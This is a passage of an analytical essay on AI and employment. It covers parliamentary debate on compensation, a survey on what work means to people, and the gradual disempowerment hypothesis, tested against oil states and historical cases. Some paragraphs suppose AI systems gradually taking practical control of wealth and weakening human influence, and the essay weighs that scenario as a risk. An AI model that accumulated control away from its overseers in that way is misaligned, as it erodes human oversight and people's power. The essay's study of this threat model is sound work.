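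Human coders checked the model's results. On 538 speeches, the model agreed with the main coder 98% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. A second coder reviewed 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 86%. The model was somewhat less accurate about the proposed responses, but the difference was far too small to explain the main result.

Of the proposals in speeches about AI and work, 55.2% were for enablement and investment, 21.8% for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensation. Compensation came up only about 125 times in more than three years. Around 80 of these mentions concerned income support, as when a Canadian New Democrat connected AI with unemployment insurance, and the rest concerned shorter working hours.

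Even the figure for regulation overstates how many responses were meant to protect jobs. Of the responses in that category, 36% concerned copyright and the creative industries, the largest share. Safeguards against losing work made up 27%, or about 6% of all responses.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 9 speeches in 10 | Regulation and restriction |
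| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
| Radical right | Much like the mainstream right | Enablement and investment |

The radical right's position is the most surprising, because these parties had gained support from workers exposed to automation. They described AI as a threat only slightly more often than the mainstream right did, and they too wanted to speed up its adoption. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit a new issue into the language they already use. The radical right is more used to talking about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries than about workplace regulation. These parties can also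 keep anxious workers' votes by talking about immigration, so they may see little need for a policy on automation.

The social democrats, historically the party family closest to the unions, also leaned towards adoption. Some of their speeches warned of harm to workers and called for rules, while others promised modernisation. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even within the same family. That could weaken workers' influence further, since a party that is critical of AI in opposition may become less so in office. But Chueri and Törnberg compared different parties at the same time as well as the same parties over time, so they don't claim that taking office makes a party more favourable to AI.

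Speeches are weak evidence about policy. A government can spend a lot on displaced workers without anyone mentioning AI in a debate, because unemployment insurance pays people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Much policy is also made in committees, ministries and negotiations with employers, which these records of plenary debates leave out. The 33 parliaments were included because they had usable records, so they are not a random sample.

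AI and work was also still a minor subject, rising from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026. Compensation may be rare because few people had yet lost jobs in a way politicians could see. The handloom weavers' MPs proposed remedies only after decades of falling pay, so parties that are silent now may still offer compensation later.

### What would replace a job

If parties do turn to compensation, money may not be enough. For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs, who is not the co-author of the study of downward mobility, works at the University of Oxford and at the AI company Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The polling organisation More in Common carried it out. The Indian respondents answered online, and 77% of them had degrees, so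 they do not represent the country's workforce.

Jacobs asked people how important various features of a job were to them and sorted 6,224 workers by what they valued most. A third cared most about the work itself, such as its purpose or the chance to learn. Another 26% put pay and benefits first, 23% the company of others and 17% status. These shares were similar among rich and poor and among office and manual workers. However, the shares depend on how Jacobs broke ties. Nearly a third of these workers gave two or more features the same top score, and he assigned them to whichever of those features fewer people rated so highly. He acknowledges that this often classified people as valuing something else more than pay when they valued both equally.

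He then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to give up their jobs. His model gives the answer as

**income needed = salary + money value of (the job's other benefits − the benefits of life without it)**

Someone who earns $50,000 a year and would pay $5,000 a year to keep the company and purpose that work provides would need a guaranteed $55,000 to be as well off without the job. If free time is worth $10,000 more to them than those benefits, $40,000 is enough.

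Interviewers offered people 60% of their salary to leave their jobs and raised the offer in steps to 120%. Slightly more than half would leave for 80% or less, and three quarters for their full salary. A fifth refused even 120%. Among people who valued the work itself, 23% refused the highest offer, compared with 14% of those who put pay first. People who cared most about status would leave for the least money, apparently because many planned to start a business or find a better job.

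Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but would not fully make up for lost work. His survey figures support this for a sizeable minority, but they suggest that for most people a reliable income would more than compensate. However, the choice was hypothetical and assumed that the payments would continue, and choosing to leave a job differs from losing it to a machine.

Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would settle for less income. A one-standard-deviation increase in this expectation was associated with a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in the income they asked for. The bargaining formula would predict this drop if workers thought their jobs would soon be worth less. But this is a correlation, and pessimistic people may both expect AI to replace them and ask for less.

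### Whether fear of AI is changing votes

Robots mainly threatened manual workers, but white-collar workers are more likely to feel threatened by AI. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Workers who expected AI to take their own job were not yet any more likely than others to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued in work. One explanation is that these parties offer nothing to people worried about AI. Another is that many people who expect to be replaced are enthusiastic users of AI. Among those who valued the work itself and thought AI would replace them, 44% expected AI to be good for the number of jobs in their industry.

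Workers who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on their country's politics, especially if they valued something other than pay. Someone who simply dislikes AI will answer both questions negatively, so this result is less informative than it sounds. A better test comes from about 1,500 British workers, whom Jacobs also asked about politics in general. Those who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the political and economic system is "rigged" in favour of the rich and powerful. The link was clearest among people who valued status or the work itself, which fits Kurer's argument. But people who already distrusted the system may have expected the worst from AI for that reason, and Jacobs says he cannot tell from his data which came first.

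Another of his results fits the argument less well. Before he took expected harm into account, the British workers who put pay first were the most likely to call the system rigged. They were also further to the left on economic questions than the others. Ordinary economic grievances still led some people to want redistribution.

Some politicians on the left have begun to propose laws in response to fears of job losses. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million jobs in the United States within ten years. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building new AI data centres. In Europe, green and left-wing members of parliament have asked for workers to have rights to information, explanations and human oversight when software makes decisions about them. Chueri and Törnberg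 expect positions to shift if job losses become visible, which could revive demands for compensation or give radical-right parties a reason to turn against AI.

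## What the cases imply for gradual human disempowerment

If AI eliminates many jobs, the people who held them can still vote for an income, for retraining or for limits on the machines. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that those votes would count for less than they do now, since governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to scenarios in which machines suddenly seize power. For it to come true, companies, ministries and armies only have to keep replacing people with something cheaper or better, even if no machine ever disobeys its owner.

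### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well on the whole. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because companies need workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas need people to spread them. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

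AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens' cooperation. A government that wants to break up a lawful, peaceful protest today needs police to turn up, clerks to process the arrests and taxpayers to fund both, and enough refusals can stop it. If machines did the policing and paperwork, and taxes on AI companies covered the cost, those refusals would no longer matter. The protesters would keep their legal rights but have fewer ways to make anyone respect them.

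Formal power can last a long time after it stops affecting decisions. British monarchs still give their assent to every law, but none has refused it since 1708. People might likewise keep voting after elections have stopped deciding much.

Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has less reason to restrain them. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, that material could persuade them that none of this needs to change.

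Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may grow richer. If a country's income rises from 100 to 1,000 and the part that people control rises from 90 to 200, they can buy more than twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls from 90% to 20%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need, perhaps because companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with little influence could not defend their living standards, and it could then be impossible to reverse.

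The argument about culture is the hardest to check against history. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises it in particular. The argument is that cultures have survived only by keeping their members productive and therefore alive. Once machines do the work, a culture could flourish while harming the people in it. Every group from the scribes to the screenwriters lived in a society that still needed human work, so their experience gives no evidence either way about this danger.

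### Countries that live on oil

Every country still depends on its people's work, but some governments can fund themselves without it. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position.

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. If a government spends $100,000 educating a child who then pays an extra $150,000 in tax over a lifetime, it gains $50,000. If AI does the work that the child would have done, the government gets no extra tax and loses the $100,000. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone with the money would have a reason to fund the schools.

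A government could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Drago and Laine expect international competition to discourage this, because a country that paid a generous basic income might fall behind rivals that did not. They also think AI would be worse than oil for ordinary people, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, guard it and run the ministries.

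Torvik (2009) notes in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* that resource-rich countries grew more slowly than others on average over four decades. But some, such as Norway and Botswana, did well, while others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, did poorly.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of Drago and Laine's examples, is weak evidence that easy revenue makes rulers neglect their people. The country has minerals worth over $24 trillion, and nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But these minerals are still in the ground, so they bring in no revenue, and the country has suffered decades of war, which could help explain its poverty.

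Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had its own autocrat, who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109.

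Eibl and Hertog think that such rulers spend on welfare when they judge that their survival depends on it. Oman's sultan spent his first years on the throne fighting a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If that explains his welfare spending, Omanis got their hospitals because some of them had threatened his rule, since the state needed little of their work and they could not vote him out. The case is encouraging only if people can still threaten their rulers.

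Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Long before it found oil, Norway had capable officials and a critical press, and it had been a stable democracy since 1905. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the country used those institutions to keep the wealth under political control, through heavy state involvement in production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large income. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

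Norway's case is relevant because most rich countries would enter an AI economy as democracies. Drago and Laine reply that few of them are as well run as Norway, but a stronger reply is that Norway's government never stopped needing its citizens. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, and Norwegians still pay income tax, serve in the army and staff the ministries. Their experience suggests that a democracy can share out a windfall, but it doesn't show what would happen in a democracy whose government needed its citizens only for their votes. Saudi Arabia's government, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, depends less on its citizens, but the country was not a democracy to begin with.

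Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI companies and their customers rose to the share of government revenue that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia.

### What the earlier groups can test

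The groups in earlier sections lost the value of a skill, while the gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns people who lose nearly all their economic usefulness. The historical cases can still be used to test parts of the argument.

| Claim | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it | What the cases leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get better treatment while others need their work | Sharecroppers, whose landlords stopped helping them once machines picked the cotton | Sharecroppers again, because landlords who needed labour used law and violence to keep it cheap | How a government treats citizens whose work it does not need |
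| People lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them | Handloom weavers and London printers | Wagon drivers and Lancashire mule spinners | Whether anyone keeps it when machines can do most jobs |
| Formal rights then weaken | Print unions that lost recognition, and firemen who lost a right to strike | British workers and Black southerners, who gained the vote | Whether the vote lasts when few people's work is needed |
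| Losses spread from one area to another | Delta field hands, who lost work while a county cut off their food aid | American farmers, who kept their subsidies as their numbers fell | What happens when AI also shapes culture |
| The loss is permanent | Most older weavers and telephone operators | Samurai families and the sons of slaveholders | Whether children recover when there is no other trade to enter |

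The evidence is strongest on bargaining power. Even the apparent exceptions fit the hypothesis, because wagon drivers and mule spinners kept their power by staying useful. Their cases show that people don't always lose power when a machine devalues their skill, but not that they can keep it once employers stop needing them altogether.

Being needed also protected workers less reliably than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Cotton planters had reason both to help the workers they needed and to control them, and both reasons weakened once machines picked the cotton. A government that no longer needed its citizens might neglect them, but it would have less reason to force them to work.

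The cases support the hypothesis least on formal rights. No group lost the vote because machines had replaced its members. In 1813, when there were still hardly any power looms, Parliament repealed the law that let magistrates set weavers' wages. Governments that still needed people to fight and administer took away the legal privileges of the samurai and the Chinese scholars. The rights that weakened after machines arrived were narrower rights over who did particular jobs.

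But people usually gained political rights while the labor of most workers around them was becoming more valuable. British wages were rising when Parliament extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, and most Black southerners who moved north found jobs there. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns a society where most workers' labor is no longer becoming more valuable, so the spread of voting rights is only weak evidence against it.

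Some groups also had a formal say in politics but gained little from it. The handloom weavers got hearings but no minimum wage. More recently, workers exposed to robots have changed how they vote but have not won limits on robots, and members of parliament have hardly mentioned compensation when discussing AI and work. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this, though it also happens to most minorities in a democracy.

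### Why the past may mislead

In the past, skills lost their value one trade at a time. Older workers often never recovered, but younger people could enter a trade that machines had not reached. If AI does most cognitive work, the next generation would have to find mainly physical work, until robots can do that too. Retraining would be of little use if AI learned the new trade before the worker did.

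Job losses on a large scale could also help workers politically. Handloom weavers were a minority that Parliament could refuse without much risk. If half of all voters lost their jobs, no government that faced real elections could ignore them so easily. Displaced workers today start with legal rights, public pensions and sometimes savings that few weavers had.

Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens work inside the institutions they would need to influence. Officials draft the laws, lawyers argue over them and journalists decide which complaints get attention. Samurai families' experience of government helped them in a similar way after 1876. Clerks and lawyers threatened by AI should be able to defend themselves better than farm labourers could.

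But this advantage lasts only as long as they hold the jobs. Officials can no longer delay an order or warn a reporter once AI has replaced them. Like the London printers before the Wapping plant was ready, cognitive workers may have more influence now than they will have by the time they are sure they need it.

AI could weaken revolt as well as strikes. Soldiers began the rising at Wuchang that brought down China's last dynasty, and a government with automated weapons would have fewer soldiers who could change sides. The poor would also have less to gain from revolting. In the earlier example of the threat of revolution, poor households had £50 each and could get £60 by revolting, because nearly half the country's wealth survived. If the rich drew all their income from data centres that stopped working in a revolt, poor households would still have only £50 each.

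Organising a revolt may become harder too. To explain why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its end, Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, builds on models in which people join a protest only if they expect others to join. People in a city square can see how large the crowd is, but people who each receive a different personalised feed may not find out how many others share their grievance. In Ova's model, they then stay at home unless conditions are extreme.

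Ova also assumes that people revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and that they gradually get used to the new conditions. At plausible rates of adjustment, the opportunity to revolt lasts about four to nine years. China's revolution came six years after the examinations ended, which is consistent with this estimate, but one case is weak evidence. If the assumption is right, a slow loss of influence is more dangerous than a fast one, because there may never be a time when enough people feel the loss together.

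This is theory, and it leaves much unexplained. Ova argues that elites redistribute only as much income as they must to prevent a revolt. In 2019 incomes before taxes and benefits were about equally unequal in the United States, Britain and Finland, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person receives everything). Taxes and benefits lowered the coefficients to 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. It is hard to believe that Finland redistributes more because its rich are more afraid of revolution. Elections, unions and ideas of fairness seem likelier reasons, and a government could keep responding to them after revolt had become hopeless.

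### Whether owning the machines would be enough

People could lose their wages and still live well if they owned the machines. How much this would matter depends on how closely AI substitutes for human thinking, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a standard formula to show why. With human and AI work weighted equally, it gives

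**human share of the income from cognitive work = H^ω ÷ (H^ω + A^ω)**

H is the amount of human cognitive work and A the amount that AI does. ω is negative when the work requires both, and between 0 and 1 when AI can do it alone. Suppose H and A both start at 1, so that people get half the income, and A then grows to 100. People's share rises to 99% if ω is −1, because their work has become scarce relative to AI's, but falls to 9% if ω is 0.5.

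Growiec and colleagues expect AI to move from the first situation to the second. They argue that computers and robots would eventually be the scarce input, and that nearly all income would go to their owners, who would be a small group under present conditions. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Capital can be more concentrated than brainpower because there is no limit to how much of it one person can own.

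In their survey, Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at capital would reduce inequality for long. A government could give every citizen a stake in the machines, or tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income that rises with profits. This would be harder for a country without its own AI companies, because many of the profits would go abroad. The survey covers the effects of such policies, but a government would still need a reason to adopt them.

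People who own a great deal may still lose control. Britain's landowners had most of the country's capital and dominated Parliament when industrialisation began, and new industries needed capital. Yet over the next century and a half they lost their leading position, mostly peacefully. The fastest growth was in factories and railways, and landowners could not easily buy a share of every new firm in advance. The founders and managers who understood these businesses kept much of the gain. Human investors might have the same trouble with AI-run companies, especially if the AI understands the business much better than they do.

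Small losses in people's share of economic gains can add up. Suppose people own everything at first, and total wealth then doubles ten times. With each doubling, people keep 80% of the gains on what they own, and the other 20% comes under the control of AI systems, which keep all the gains on what they already control. By the end, people are 357 times as rich as at the start but own only 35% of the total. The law does not currently let AI systems own property, so at first this control would have to be practical rather than legal, like managers' control over shareholders' money.

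Drago and Laine predict nearly the opposite. They expect whoever has capital when AI replaces labour to keep the advantage permanently, because money could then buy any talent directly and no gifted newcomer could outwork the rich. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay they later adapted for the series, describes the main danger as a society with less reason to care about people and fewer ways to change. If the landowners are the better guide, today's shareholders are not safe either, but people who live by working and have few savings lose in both cases.

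The AI researcher Matthew Barnett draws a more optimistic lesson from the aristocracy. In a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) presented *Gradual Disempowerment*, he suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Few people now regret that aristocrats lost influence through industrialisation. Because the economy was growing, aristocrats did not have to become poorer, and many other people gained. Barnett thinks that AI systems may also have interests that count morally, so their rise could resemble that of the commoners. People might have little reason to object to holding only a third of the wealth if they were 357 times as rich.

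How well the analogy holds depends on who takes over. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same clean water and safe streets and often married into the old families. If AI systems have no experiences, nobody enjoys the gains that people give up. And if their needs differ from ours, they may use the land and energy for something else. Barnett himself, in a forecast that Drago and Laine quote, puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. If wages did fall that far, a peaceful decline would be comfortable only for people who had another income and could protect it.

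### Replies to the critics

Governments already support many people who do no paid work, such as children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. States' need for taxpayers and soldiers explains part of this spending, because most of the recipients have worked, will work or have relatives who do. But pensioners also get help because they vote and because many people think it wrong to abandon the old. It is uncertain how much support such motives would sustain if nearly everyone needed it.

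Another objection is that some people would always end up in charge, such as a dictator who needs no workers or the owners of an AI company. On this view, the danger is the old one of power concentrating in a few hands, not a threat to humanity as a whole. The distinction would matter little to those who had lost their influence, though it does affect the remedy. A parliament can try to stop a person who is grabbing power, but it is less clear whom to stop when thousands of firms each replace a few employees.

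In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the problem elsewhere, like the pea in a shell game. When asked what will make the economy serve people who do not work, they point to the government. When asked what will make the government do so, they point to voters or culture, although AI may be weakening those as well.

The comparison is a fair challenge, but one institution has sometimes rescued people whom another had failed. The senators who took up the cause of the Mississippi Delta's field hands were free to do so because they did not depend on the planters. A politician whose budget came from AI companies might be less free. One reader of Kulveit's post objected that people, though usually short-sighted, sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

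People also disagree about how much improved engineering could help. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that present technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because even if those plans fully succeeded, nobody would know what to do next. Another thought this inaccurate, citing corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Such a system could warn its users that they were giving away too much control. Each user might still ignore the warning, much as farmers who regretted the falling price of oats kept buying tractors.

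Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing the process, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

### Young workers in 2026

The hypothesis is about a future in which machines do most cognitive work, and employment figures for 2026 show at most the beginning of it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where AI could do the most.

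Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to help with their own work.

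Drago and Laine predicted something like this in April 2025, which they called "pyramid replacement". They expected large companies to begin by cutting entry-level hiring, which saves money without layoffs. Layoffs would follow, perhaps during a recession, and AI would then replace people at increasingly senior levels, eventually including senior managers. The payroll records fit the first stage but show no sign of the later ones.

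Critics have offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed remote work or excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. This gap barely changed when they adjusted for interest rates, and it fell to 15 points when they adjusted for remote work. The pattern remained when they excluded technology firms.

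Education is the more serious alternative explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap was also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as an early warning and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

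If AI is the cause, the losses are falling on young people with very little bargaining power. They can't strike against a company that never hired them. Existing employees may hardly notice that recruiting has stopped, and unions have often accepted fewer jobs for newcomers in return for keeping their members' jobs, as New York's printers did. But these young people can vote, and at 22 they have many more elections ahead of them than a displaced printer of 55 had.

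The labour share would be a better measure of whether income was moving from workers to owners than employment among the young, which could fall without such a shift. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers the labour share in European regions. They also say that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, which they attribute to slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise.
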